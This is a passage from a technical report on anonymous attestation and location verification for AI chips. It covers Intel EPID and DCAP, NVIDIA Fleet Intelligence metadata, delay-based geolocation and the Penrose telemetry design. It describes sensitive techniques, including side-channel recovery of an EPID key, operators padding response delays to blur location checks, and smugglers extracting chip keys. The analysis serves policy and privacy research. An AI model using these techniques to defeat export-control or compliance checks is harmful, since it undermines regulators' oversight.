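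To join a group, a processor also had to send Intel its Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a permanent identifier that Intel used to choose the group. Swami concludes that joining was not anonymous at all. This need not expose later signatures, since Intel doesn't learn the processor's secret key, f, when it joins. However, the processor also uploaded an encrypted backup of f to Intel. Intel said that it did not keep one of the two root keys needed to decrypt the backup, but Swami could not establish how that root key was made and advised users to assume that Intel knew f. If it did, Intel could have tested any signature against any processor by checking whether K = B^f, because the scheme does not protect operators from a chip maker that keeps copies of the processors' secret keys.

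Chen and colleagues proposed OPERA, which keeps the group signatures but reveals less to Intel. A separate issuer creates its own EPID group, and a small program on each machine joins it. Intel verifies this program periodically, perhaps once a day, but the program signs reports for other programs without contacting Intel. It rounds its timestamps to the day so that they don't become a fingerprint. Users have to trust that the published code does only what it should, and they still need proxies to hide their network addresses. The anonymity set would also shrink to the machines that had joined that issuer's group, which for AI chips might belong to a handful of operators.

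### Recovering the secret key from the cache

In 2018, Dall, De Micheli and colleagues showed in *CacheQuote* that Intel's program for producing EPID signatures leaked information about f. They ran the program on a Dell laptop and watched its use of the cache, a small fast memory inside the processor. Their code filled the cache with its own data, let the signing program execute a few instructions, and timed how long it took to reload the data. A slow reload meant that the signing program had used that part of the cache.

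The leak revealed the approximate length of the nonce r. Intel's code processed r five bits at a time and skipped leading zeros, so a short nonce took fewer rounds of the main loop. A full-length nonce took 51 rounds, while one that began with seven zero bits, as about 1 in 128 do, took 49. Intel's programmers had protected other parts of the routine against cache attacks, but an attacker could still observe the number of rounds.

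Since s = r + cf (mod p) and the attacker knows s and c, learning that r is unusually small narrows the possible values of f. Each 49-round signature reveals about seven bits, so 37 of them reveal 259 bits, slightly more than the length of f. Lattice reduction, a standard technique, combines this information to recover f. The researchers needed about 10,600 signatures to collect 37 usable ones automatically, because their software recognised fewer than half of the short nonces. Inspecting doubtful measurements by hand would bring the total below 7,500. With 8,000 signatures and a mixture of nonce lengths, the final calculation took 4.5 seconds.

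Only Intel could have used the attack in practice, because the signing program encrypted every signature so that only Intel's service could read it. To run the experiment, the researchers had to replace Intel's encryption key with their own. The attack also required full control of the machine's operating system, so a malicious Intel would have needed access to the target machine or help from someone who had it. Once Intel had f, it could have recognised the machine's past and future signatures without accessing the machine again.

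The researchers reported the flaw, which received the identifier CVE-2018-3691, to Intel in January 2018. The flaw was in the code, not the EPID scheme, so the fix is a routine that takes the same number of rounds for every nonce.

An AI chip that reported once a day would take 29 years to produce 10,600 signatures, but one that reported hourly would take less than 15 months. Frequent reporting therefore makes such flaws easier to exploit, although the operator's control of the host should keep most attackers out. An attacker could usually identify the operator far more easily from metadata, because that requires no access to the machine.

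### The replacement

When *CacheQuote* appeared, Intel was already preparing an alternative for servers, which it announced in December 2018 as Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). DCAP uses ordinary signatures. Intel issues each machine a certificate for a key unique to that machine, and this key certifies a second key, which signs the reports. Intel's certificate specification ties the first key to the machine's current patch level, but the PPID stays the same when the patch level changes. Anyone who sees the same certificate with two reports knows that the same machine signed both.

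A data centre can fetch the certificates when it installs its machines and keep copies on its own network. Intel's *Orientation Guide* describes a local server for this purpose and software that lets the data centre check reports itself. Intel then takes no part in individual attestations. The machine's owner, rather than Intel, also decides which programs may read the PPID.

| | EPID service | DCAP |
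|---|---|---|
| What a report reveals about the machine | Processor type and patch level | Which machine it is |
| Who checks reports | Intel | The data centre, its customer or another third party |
| What Intel learns from daily use | Which company attested which program, and when | Little, if the data centre keeps local copies |
| Effective number of operators in the twelve-site example | 2.4, with the patch levels above | 1, if the verifier knows who owns each certificate |

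The last row assumes that AI chips used each design and that the verifier had no other metadata.

Intel gave several reasons for the change. *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) says large enterprises and service providers had consistently asked to build their own attestation systems. The *Orientation Guide* adds that some networks could not reach internet services, some organisations disliked leaving trust decisions to outsiders, and distributed applications worked better without a single point of verification. It also mentions environments whose requirements conflict with EPID's privacy. Intel does not name them, but a data centre that has to keep track of its machines would be an obvious example. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* still lists preventing anonymity "where it is not permitted" among the new system's uses.

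The newest third-generation models of Xeon Scalable, Intel's main server processor line, supported only DCAP. In a 2022 support article, Intel said that data centre customers had moved away from EPID because DCAP gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel's infrastructure. All later Xeon Scalable processors would also omit EPID. Intel shut down the EPID attestation service for SGX on 2 April 2025, saying that many products that had used it were past the end of their servicing lifetimes. DCAP, which uses ordinary signatures, is now the only remote attestation Intel supports for SGX.

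### How much server operators wanted anonymity

Most server operators seem to have put little value on hiding which machine had signed an attestation report. The party checking the report was often the operator itself or a customer that wanted to know where its program was running, and hiding the machine's identity would have been a nuisance to either.

One exception was Signal, a messaging service that used SGX to compare users' contact lists with its own records without seeing the lists. According to Dall and colleagues, Signal used unlinkable attestation so that Intel could not tell which servers provided the service. Operators that preferred DCAP may also have wanted privacy from Intel, because under EPID Intel could see which company was attesting which program, and when, even though it could not identify the machine. DCAP let a data centre keep all of that information to itself.

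The move to DCAP is weak evidence about whether customers valued anonymity, because they couldn't choose it separately. EPID for SGX came with Intel's online checking service, and DCAP came with individual certificates. A customer that wanted both anonymity and independence from Intel's service had to give up one of them or adopt something experimental such as OPERA. The explanations for the move also come from Intel, which benefits because it no longer has to run a free service for every attestation.

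An operator reporting to a regulator would have different interests, because the law would require it to report to a body that might fine it or pass information to others. A company that is happy to let its own security team or a paying customer see which machine signed might strongly object to letting a foreign inspectorate see it. The owners of SGX servers also had little reason to worry that a rival state would estimate their computing capacity from attestation records. Their choice of DCAP is therefore weak evidence of what operators of frontier AI sites would accept under a treaty.

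Recent Xeon Scalable processors have no EPID, so AI servers built around them cannot fall back on the host processor for anonymous signatures. A regulator that wanted such signatures would have to persuade chip makers to add support for them to future hardware, and server customers have given Intel little commercial reason to do so.

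## NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence: network addresses, device details and response delays

NVIDIA already receives regular reports from AI chips in its customers' data centres through a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The service is not meant to be anonymous, since operators use it to find which GPUs are overheating, failing or running old firmware. But NVIDIA publishes a list of the data it collects, so we can consider how much that data would still reveal about the operator if the chips signed anonymously and everything that names a device were removed.

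### How the service works

To join, an operator installs a small program called an agent on each machine. The agent streams readings such as temperature and power use to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator can view its fleet on a dashboard. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so operators can check what it sends, and says the agent can't change a machine's settings.

The agent also collects signed firmware measurements from each GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's online attestation service, which checks their integrity. The checks run once a day or when the operator requests one, and they cover only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without these checks.

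NVIDIA uses the word "anonymous" for the fault signals it plans to pool from all its customers to predict failures, but it does not explain how it will make the signals anonymous.

In December 2025, NVIDIA described Fleet Intelligence as optional and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The requirement is meant to let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, audits them. NVIDIA says that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as two of the eight buildings at Stargate Abilene hold. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA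 has not given a start date, listed the chip models covered, or said whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia, who would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped those customers get approval to buy GPUs. Intel's server customers gave up anonymity for a more convenient product, whereas a neocloud in Malaysia needs approval to buy its chips at all.

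### Removing the identifiers

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists 45 items that describe each machine, and dozens of readings that the agent sends repeatedly. Nine of the 45 identify a specific piece of equipment, or nearly do: two identifiers for the machine, its hostname, the GPU's identifier and serial number, the network card's hardware address, and three identifiers for the disk and its partition.

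If NVIDIA deleted these nine items and replaced the GPU's individual certificate with an anonymous signature, the other 36 items and all the readings would remain. NVIDIA has not proposed such a system, so the effects described below are inferences from the list, using numbers from the twelve-site example.

### From an address to an operator

The machine's public internet address is the most revealing of the 36. Five regional registries hand out addresses in blocks, and anyone can look up a block's holder in a public directory called Whois. The domain name system, which links names to addresses, sometimes also lists a name for the individual machine. A large operator often holds blocks under its own name, so one lookup would identify it. A smaller operator may use addresses held by its landlord or network carrier, so the lookup would return that company's name instead.

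Suppose that A and B send reports from their own address blocks, while C, D and E share a carrier. The observer can name the operator for the 57.5% of reports that come from A or B. For the rest, three candidates remain, with an effective size of 3.0. Averaged over all reports, the uncertainty about the operator falls from 2.2 bits to 0.67, an effective size of 1.6. An observer who obtained the carrier's customer records would reduce the effective size to 1.

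*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that network addresses are a poor way to prove where a chip is, because a dishonest owner can send its traffic through a machine somewhere else. One demonstration of this kind of trick cost less than $120. A regulator looking for smugglers therefore shouldn't trust addresses, but they can still help an outsider guess who sent an anonymous report, since most operators have no reason to fake them.

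A relay would hide the address a report comes from, but Fleet Intelligence also writes the machine's public address into the report itself. The operator would have to delete that field as well, or the recipient would still see the address.

The observer can use an address to group reports and so estimate a site's capacity, even if no directory can link that address to an operator. Machines in a data centre often reach the internet through a few shared public addresses, and the private addresses on the list show which machines are on the same internal network.

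### Boot times and error counts

The agent reports the machine's last boot time to the second. This value stays the same until the next restart, so it works as a temporary serial number. If each server in the twelve-site example holds eight chips, there are 250,000 servers. If each last started at a random moment in the past 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, any given server has a 97% chance of being the only one with its boot time.

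The boot time in NVIDIA's sample also includes a time zone, two hours ahead of UTC. Many operators set their servers to UTC, but an operator that used local time would reveal the site's approximate longitude.

Restarting the machine changes the boot time, but lifetime error counts can still link reports from before and after the restart. Bits in a GPU's memory occasionally flip, and the GPU corrects most of these errors automatically. Fleet Intelligence collects the total number of errors over the GPU's life, which never goes down. If one report shows 1,437 corrected errors and a report after the restart shows 1,439, on the same model with almost the same amount of disk space in use, the same GPU probably sent both. An observer could also compare the number of memory rows that the GPU has replaced with spares. New GPUs would have no errors yet, so these counts would not tell them apart. NVIDIA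 does not publish how many errors a typical GPU accumulates, so it is hard to tell what share of a fleet an observer could follow this way.

Because the counters link a machine's reports to each other, an engineer who even once sends a report directly from the company's address instead of through the relay reveals which company is behind all the machine's reports, both earlier and later.

Rounding the figures would hide individual machines well, but it could still reveal their site. If the agent gave only the date of the last start, about 2,800 servers in the example would share each date. However, operators tend to restart whole buildings at once, after maintenance or a power cut. Suppose that D restarts all 6,250 servers at its small site D2 on one day and an observer hears about it. About 2,700 servers elsewhere have the same date, so a report with that date has a 70% chance of coming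 from D2, up from 2.5% before the observer saw the date.

### Software versions and storage layout

Seven of the remaining items are the version numbers of the operating system, its kernel, the GPU driver, the GPU firmware, NVIDIA's programming tools, the software that runs containers and the agent itself. Like the patch levels in Intel's reports, they tend to be the same throughout one operator's fleet. But Fleet Intelligence collects several independent versions, and their combination can isolate an operator even when none of them would alone.

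Suppose A and C use one operating system, and B, D and E use another. A and B have installed the newest driver, and the others have not. Knowing only the operating system, or only whether the driver is the newest, leaves at least two candidates.

| | Newest driver | Older driver |
|---|---|---|
| First operating system | A | C |
| Second operating system | B | D or E |

Together, the two items, each with two possible values, identify operators A, B and C outright. Only D and E, which have a quarter of the chips, are still hard to tell apart. The average uncertainty about the operator falls from 2.2 bits to 0.25, an effective anonymity set size of 1.2.

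The observer has to know which kernel and driver versions each operator runs, but a cloud company can't easily keep this secret because a customer who rents a machine can usually look them up with a couple of commands. A state-run site that rents nothing out would be harder to study.

Storage layout could similarly identify an operator. Fleet Intelligence collects each disk's size, type, maker, model, name and place in the file system. Engineers normally configure thousands of machines from one template, so a quirk in the template, such as an unusual disk name, would appear across the fleet and probably nowhere else. The agent's settings could also identify an operator. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, each agent now reports how often it takes readings, so an operator that chose an unusual interval would stand out.

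### What removing the details would cost

All of these items have a legitimate purpose, so each defence has a cost.

| Item | What it reveals | Possible defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public address | Often the operator | Delete it and send reports through a relay | Someone has to run the relay, and NVIDIA can't trace outside access |
| Boot time | Which reports came from one machine | Give only the month | NVIDIA can't spot machines that restart too often |
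| Lifetime error counts | The same, even after a restart | Report only whether the GPU needs replacing | NVIDIA can't rank GPUs by error history |
| Software versions | Which fleet the machine belongs to | Prove only that each version is on an approved list | The verifier can't see how fast a patch spreads |
| Storage layout | The operator's standard template | Delete it | The operator has to monitor its own disks |

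These drawbacks mainly affect fleet maintenance. A regulator that wanted to confirm that chips run approved firmware would need very few of the 45 items. An operator could therefore send full data to NVIDIA under its own name and a separate, much shorter anonymous report to the regulator. If NVIDIA also checked the anonymous reports, however, it could identify the operator by matching the two streams on time and firmware version.

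### How a response delay limits distance

NVIDIA did not explain in its November announcement how Fleet Intelligence will determine a chip's location. A year earlier, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional NVIDIA feature that could indicate which country a chip was running in, using the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers.

The method needs servers in known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time taken. The chip can't prepare its reply in advance because it doesn't know the number. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

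maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after 3 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 300 km from the landmark, roughly the distance between Singapore and Kuala Lumpur. Each landmark's measurement limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Any time the chip spends signing during the exchange lengthens the delay and makes the circle larger. An anonymous signature takes more computation than an ordinary one, so designers would want the chip to do the slow part before or after the timed exchange.

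IAPS also considers using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, in case someone sends the reply by radio or satellite. The maximum possible distance then rises to 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. No one can beat this limit, but a chip that has to prove it is within a certain distance gets only two thirds as long to reply. Based on some experiments with real response times, IAPS expects honest chips to fail this stricter test often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

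Real networks are slower than the formula assumes because cables and routes are not straight. IAPS traced a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, through Stockholm, Munich, Helsinki and other cities, although Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart. Distance estimates therefore work best with a landmark close to the chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research in which fewer than 500 landmarks were enough for good accuracy worldwide.

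IAPS believes a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A working version exists at small scale. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, reports that a small team of data centre security experts demonstrated the method on the H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also reports a successful H100 demonstration and adds that companies already use the technology commercially.

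Estimates of accuracy differ widely:

| Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| IAPS, general range | 10 to 1,000 km |
| IAPS, best recent algorithms with excellent landmark coverage | Median error under 10 km |
| FAI | Median of about 60 miles (97 km) |
| CSET, as relayed by Voltgrid News | About 20 miles (32 km) at best |

CSET is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Voltgrid News took its figure from an article in Tech Times. The estimate is more pessimistic than the best result IAPS cites, and probably closer to what a regulator could expect, because few countries have ideal landmark coverage.

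*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the CSET researchers, reports their comparison of delay checks with other methods. Only delay checks and physical inspections met CSET's four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. The researchers still see serious limitations in delay checks and recommend inspections as a supplement.

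### What a delay check reveals about the operator

For export control, an error of 60 miles is often acceptable because the main question is which country the chip is in. The same error can be small enough to expose an operator, since large AI sites are few and far apart. Epoch AI's database has 15 sites in Texas. If they were spread evenly over the state, a circle with a 60-mile radius around one of them would contain on average 0.6 of the other 14. With a 20-mile radius, the average would be less than 0.1. Actual sites cluster where power is available, and the database leaves out many smaller ones, so the circle would often contain more candidates. Even an error of 20 miles would be too large to distinguish two campuses a few miles apart.

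Suppose that a delay check in the twelve-site example leaves only sites A1, B2 and D1, which have 400,000, 150,000 and 200,000 chips. Their probabilities are then 53%, 20% and 27%. The uncertainty about the operator falls from 2.2 bits to 1.5, and the effective size of the anonymity set falls from 4.6 to 2.7.

The delay check damages anonymity more when combined with other metadata. In the earlier carrier example, B sent 90% of its reports through one carrier, and every other operator sent 10% of its own through it. If this report also came through that carrier, and the choice of carrier doesn't depend on the site, the probabilities become 69% for B, 21% for A and 10% for D. B is now the most likely of the three, though it was the least likely after the delay check alone.

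An operator can obscure a chip's location simply by having its host delay replies. This can't make the chip appear closer to a landmark than it is, but it enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. For example, a chip in Seoul can show that it is not in Qingdao, about 600 km away, by replying to a landmark in Seoul within 6 milliseconds, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre. If every site in South Korea delayed its replies to just under 6 milliseconds, all of them would pass this test, and their response times would be too similar to distinguish them by distance. The stricter limit, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, is 4 milliseconds. The regulator would have to accept this practice openly, because IAPS suggests treating chips as suspicious if their location is hard to estimate. The regulator would also no longer be able to notice when someone moved a chip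 within the country.

Anonymous signatures cause a more basic difficulty. A delay check proves that the signer is nearby, so a regulator looking for smuggled chips must know which chip signed. If any member of the group could answer, one chip in an approved data centre could answer for thousands that had gone elsewhere. The regulator could instead prescribe a new base each day, which would give every chip one pseudonym a day. It could then compare the number of pseudonyms near a landmark with the number of chips that should be there. It would learn no serial numbers, but the count would reveal the area's capacity, which is the capacity of a single site if the area has only one.

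Even individual keys may not stop a smuggler, who could extract a key from a chip and install it in a machine near the landmark. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead. Its method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. If this works on large fleets, a verifier able to run the test could recognise a chip whatever signature it used, and deleting serial numbers would no longer protect the operator.

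### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that is not yet law, would require some form of location check for advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, this was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The version of the Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that delay checks are only one of about four options, and that the department may choose periodic on-site audits instead.

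Supporters argue that the checks are cheap and do not affect how the chips work. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds, which weakens the objection about feasibility.

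## Penrose: collecting GPU measurements through Tor

Fleet Intelligence sends NVIDIA detailed readings under each operator's name. Penrose, a design from the University of Wisconsin-Madison and NVIDIA Research, would give chip designers performance data from many customers' GPUs without telling them whose GPUs produced it. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (McDougall, Davies et al., 2025) describes the system and a prototype. Anonymous attestation reports to a regulator could use the same components, although Penrose doesn't collect such reports itself.

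Penrose has three kinds of participant. GPU users opt in and run monitoring software, an aggregation server adds up their uploads, and a designer server, run by the chip designer, receives the totals. A "user" is an organisation that runs code on GPUs (McDougall and colleagues give OpenAI as an example), so it is usually an operator or a tenant renting an operator's chips.

### From a GPU to an upload

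A GPU program runs as a long series of small routines called kernels, which lasted 30 microseconds on average in the researchers' tests. Measuring every kernel can make a program 2 to 10 times slower, so Penrose measures one in 10,000 and regularly shifts its starting point. If the monitor samples one kernel in N and the program repeats u times, the chance of measuring a particular kernel at least once is

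P = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^u

With N = 10,000, it takes about 46,000 repetitions to reach 99%. Penrose therefore relies on many users running the same popular applications.

Designers want a separate total for each application, but the GPU's driver has access only to kernel names, not the program's name. The monitor therefore records a "snippet" of up to 10,000 consecutive kernel names. It puts every run of eight neighbouring names through 100 hash functions, which turn each run into numbers from which it is hard to recover the names. For each function, the monitor keeps only the smallest result. Similar snippets share most of these 100 numbers, so the aggregation server can recognise an application even if a few kernels change. The monitor also hashes the 100 numbers into a single value, the snippet hash, which represents the application.

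Meanwhile, the monitor sorts its measurements of, say, memory use into a 128-bin histogram. After 10,000 measurements, which take about 50 minutes at the average kernel length, it encrypts the 128 counts and uploads them with the snippet hash and the 100 numbers.

Each upload goes through a new circuit in Tor, a public network of relays. According to the Tor Project's *A short introduction to Tor*, a circuit typically has three relays, and each can identify only its neighbours on the path. The aggregation server receives the last relay's network address instead of the user's.

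### Adding numbers without reading them

Penrose encrypts the counts with the Paillier scheme, which lets anyone add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The designer server publishes two numbers, n and g, where n is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a count m, the monitor picks a random number r and computes

Enc(m) = g^m · r^n mod n²

Multiplying two encrypted counts adds their exponents of g, so the result is an encryption of their sum. A toy example with n = 15 and g = 16 shows this:

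- One GPU encrypts 3 with r = 2 and gets 16³ · 2¹⁵ mod 225 = 53.
- Another encrypts 4 with r = 7 and gets 16⁴ · 7¹⁵ mod 225 = 223.
- The aggregation server multiplies them and gets 53 · 223 mod 225 = 119.

The designer server knows that 15 is 3 × 5, so it can work out that raising the result to the fourth power removes the random part. It computes 119⁴ mod 225 = 196, which is 1 + 15 × 13. The 13 is four times the total, modulo 15, so the total is 7.

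The random number also hides repeated values. If the first GPU had picked r = 7, its 3 would have been encrypted as 28 instead of 53. The real n has 2,048 bits, which makes it far too large for anyone to find its two primes.

The aggregation server holds individual uploads but no key, and the designer server holds the key but receives only totals. If the two colluded, they could decrypt each upload, but they still wouldn't see the users' addresses, because Tor hides them from both servers.

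### What the evaluation measured

McDougall and colleagues ran 154 public AI applications on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Sampling one kernel in 10,000 slowed them by 0.045% on average and 7% at worst. Sampling one in 1,000 slowed them by 7.55% on average.

The researchers then simulated 100,000 GPUs. Their main result is over 99% application coverage within 8 hours, where coverage is the share of an application's kernels that Penrose has measured at least once. Elsewhere they give a range of 8 to 24 hours. The time depends on which applications are popular. In a simulation with 2,000 applications, 97.5% of them reached 99% coverage in 2.3 hours when all were equally common, and in 13.5 hours when applications with few kernels dominated.

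The team ran 382 experiments on a real cluster of 32 A100s, with up to 32 applications at a time. With eight or more applications, full coverage took 4 to 12 hours, and the simulator gave identical times for the same mixtures of applications.

Traffic was light, though McDougall and colleagues give two figures for 100,000 GPUs, 2 MB per second in one part of their paper and 0.12 GB per second in another. The lower figure fits the design better, since a 32 KB upload from each GPU every 50 minutes comes to about 1 MB per second. At the lower of the two published rates, the two million chips in the twelve-site example would send about 40 MB per second.

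None of these experiments tested whether someone could identify a user. The simulation also counted GPUs, not organisations. Site A3 in the twelve-site example has 100,000 chips, so a single operator could supply the whole simulated population. Its chips would repeat the same programs often enough to give excellent coverage, but the anonymity set would contain only that operator.

### The privacy claims

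In an appendix, McDougall and colleagues make three privacy claims and sketch a proof of each.

| Claim | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| The aggregation server learns nothing about the counts | Nobody can break Paillier encryption |
| The aggregation server can't trace an upload to a user, or tell that two uploads came from the same user | Tor hides the user's address |
| Neither server learns which kernels a private application runs | Nobody can reverse the hashes, and an attacker's list of known kernels is incomplete |

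An application is private if neither server has a copy of the program. All three claims assume that both servers follow the protocol and do not collude. The design is not meant to hide who takes part, and both servers may learn how often each snippet hash appears.

The argument for the second claim relies on the encrypted counts and the new Tor circuits, but it does not account for the snippet hash and the 100 numbers behind it, which are also in each upload and which the aggregation server can read. If only one user runs an application, every upload with that hash comes from that user. The hash is then a pseudonym, much like the fixed value that a chip reveals under DAA when the verifier prescribes the base.

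McDougall and colleagues acknowledge in their main text that a private application's hash probably belongs to a single user and could act as a unique identifier. They respond that the hash reveals only how often the application runs, not who runs it, and that their design allows this disclosure. This response is reasonable for a laboratory with a few GPUs among thousands of other users, but less so for a large AI operator, which may want to hide how active it is.

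A further problem for a regulator would be that Penrose assumes users send honest data. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the GPU could sign its measurements, using either the H100's individual certificate or an anonymous scheme such as EPID. Only the anonymous scheme would preserve the anonymity that Tor provides.

### When only one operator runs the code

The researchers did not test Penrose with a few large operators, so what follows is inference. Frontier developers write much of their own training code, so their largest jobs would probably produce hashes unique to them. These hashes would act as pseudonyms, and an operator would have several because different jobs would have different hashes. Minor code changes would not necessarily create new pseudonyms, because the aggregation server is designed to group similar snippets.

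The number of uploads with the same hash indicates how many chips are running the job. Suppose an observer at the aggregation server knows that each chip running a job uploads once every 50 minutes, and sees 500,000 uploads with the same hash in that time. In the twelve-site example, only A has at least 500,000 chips, so the effective number of operators falls from 4.6 to 1. If the observer's estimates of fleet sizes could be too low by a factor of 1.4, B would remain a candidate too.

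In practice the count would be rougher, because the time between uploads depends on kernel length. One test application, with unusually short kernels, would upload every 9 minutes instead of every 50. An observer who did not know the kernel length could overestimate the number of chips almost sixfold. The observer could still see when a job started, grew and stopped, and compare those dates with the operators' announcements.

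The observer could also identify the operator by obtaining its program. Anyone with a copy can run it, record the kernels and compute the same hash. A chip maker's engineers may have seen a customer's code while helping to speed it up, and the application is then no longer private in the sense the proof requires.

McDougall and colleagues propose that developers disguise their kernel names by mixing in a secret value, called a salt, when they compile a program. This makes it harder to work out which kernels a program runs, but it could make the operator easier to track. If A and B run the same open model without a salt, their uploads share a hash, but if each compiles the model with its own salt, their hashes differ.

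A unique hash also undermines the protection of adding up uploads. Penrose sets no minimum number of users for a total, so the designer server would receive and decrypt a total that covers only one operator. Official statisticians have rules against publishing such totals. The histogram could reveal something about the operator's model, since peak use of the GPU's matrix units while a model read its prompt ranged from 0.11 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.64 for Llama-3-405B in the researchers' measurements.

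### Hiding rare hashes

The aggregation server could be allowed to read a hash only after enough users have sent it. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to enforce this with cryptography. Each client derives an encryption key from its value, with help from a separate server that never learns the value. The client then encrypts the value and attaches a share of the information needed to rebuild the key. Once a set number of clients have sent the same value, the aggregation server can combine their shares and decrypt it. Processing a million messages took 20 seconds of computation and 222 MB of communication.

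STAR would need changes to solve the problem for large operators. Messages containing the same value carry the same tag, so the server can still group and count an operator's uploads. The tags change when the separate server changes its key, but a job running on 500,000 chips would still be easy to recognise afterwards by its size. STAR also counts clients, so if each GPU were a client, A's 700,000 GPUs would pass almost any threshold by themselves.

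The threshold could instead require uploads from three different operators, with someone checking that each operator counts only once. An application that only one operator runs would then never reach the threshold. That would protect the operator, but chip designers would learn nothing about private models, and learning about them is a main reason for building Penrose.

Another option is to put all private applications under one label. McDougall and colleagues measured what designers would lose by merging histograms from different models. The merged histogram still showed two main patterns of use, one heavy on computation and one heavy on memory, but no longer showed how individual models differed. That might be enough for a regulator, which could ask whether a chip was training a model without asking which program it was running.

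### Hiding among other users

Even if uploads contained no hash, Tor would hide an operator only among the operators that might have sent them. Dingledine and Mathewson (2005) explain in *Anonymity Loves Company* that anonymity networks work by "hiding users among users". A company would gain no anonymity from a network that only it used, because all the traffic leaving it would obviously be the company's. Even on a shared network, an attacker can separate one user's messages from the rest if they look different from everyone else's.

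Tor's many ordinary users provide little cover against a verifier of AI chip reports, because they use Tor to browse the web and the verifier can rule them out as senders of a report. They provide more cover against someone watching an operator's internet connection, who sees traffic entering Tor but not where it goes.

The number of operators that use the relay matters much more. In the twelve-site example, if A and D use the relay and the other three report directly, a relayed report must be from A or D, and the effective size is 1.8. The effective size rises to 2.8 if B joins, which also benefits A and D, and returns to 4.6 if all five use the relay. To keep operators anonymous, a regulator would probably have to make the relay compulsory, or at least the default.

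### Tor or a two-party relay

Thomson and Wood's *Oblivious HTTP* defines an internet standard that is a simpler alternative to Tor. The sender encrypts a message for a gateway, which the recipient normally runs, and sends it to a relay. The relay sees the sender's address but cannot read the message. It forwards the message to the gateway, which can read it but sees only the relay's address. Thomson and Wood list telemetry as a suitable use, and say the method has less overhead than Tor but gives weaker guarantees.

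| | Tor | Oblivious HTTP |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the operator's address | The first relay | The relay |
| Who knows that this operator sends reports to the verifier | No single relay | The relay |
| Who can read the reports | The verifier | The gateway, and so the verifier |
| Who could identify the sender by colluding | The first relay and either the last relay or the verifier, by matching times | The relay and the gateway |
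| Main cost | Slower delivery through several relays | Finding a relay that everyone trusts |

According to the Tor Project, a Tor client keeps the same first relay, called a guard, for a longer period, even when it builds new circuits. The guard can therefore watch an operator's traffic across many of Penrose's circuits, although it can't see the destination.

An Oblivious HTTP relay learns more, because it can estimate every operator's capacity by counting the reports from each address, without reading them or colluding with the verifier. An operator could send dummy reports to hide the real number, but the verifier would have to recognise and discard them.

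Collusion would also be easier with Oblivious HTTP than with Tor. Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood note in *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy* that a relay and gateway can link every message to its sender if they collude, and that no technical measure can guarantee they won't. The paper recommends contracts that forbid logging and sharing data, and audits to check compliance. These safeguards may not be enough if the verifier is a regulator that can legally demand the relay's records. Operators would probably want a relay that keeps no logs, or one in a country where the regulator has no such power.

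The relay could also hold reports and forward them in batches, so that an eavesdropper, or a verifier that can see traffic entering the relay, has more trouble matching the times when reports enter and leave. A daily firmware report could easily wait several hours. A delay check on a chip's location could not go through either kind of relay, because the detour would ruin the measurement.

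## Experiments that identified anonymous senders by timing

A relay hides the address a report comes from, but the verifier still sees when the report arrives, and the report may contain a timestamp. Researchers have used times like these to recognise individual computers and to find servers hidden behind Tor, and German police have used them to find a suspect. These cases all involved ordinary computers, so the claims about AI chips below are inferences, with numbers from the twelve-site example.

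### Recognising a computer by its clock

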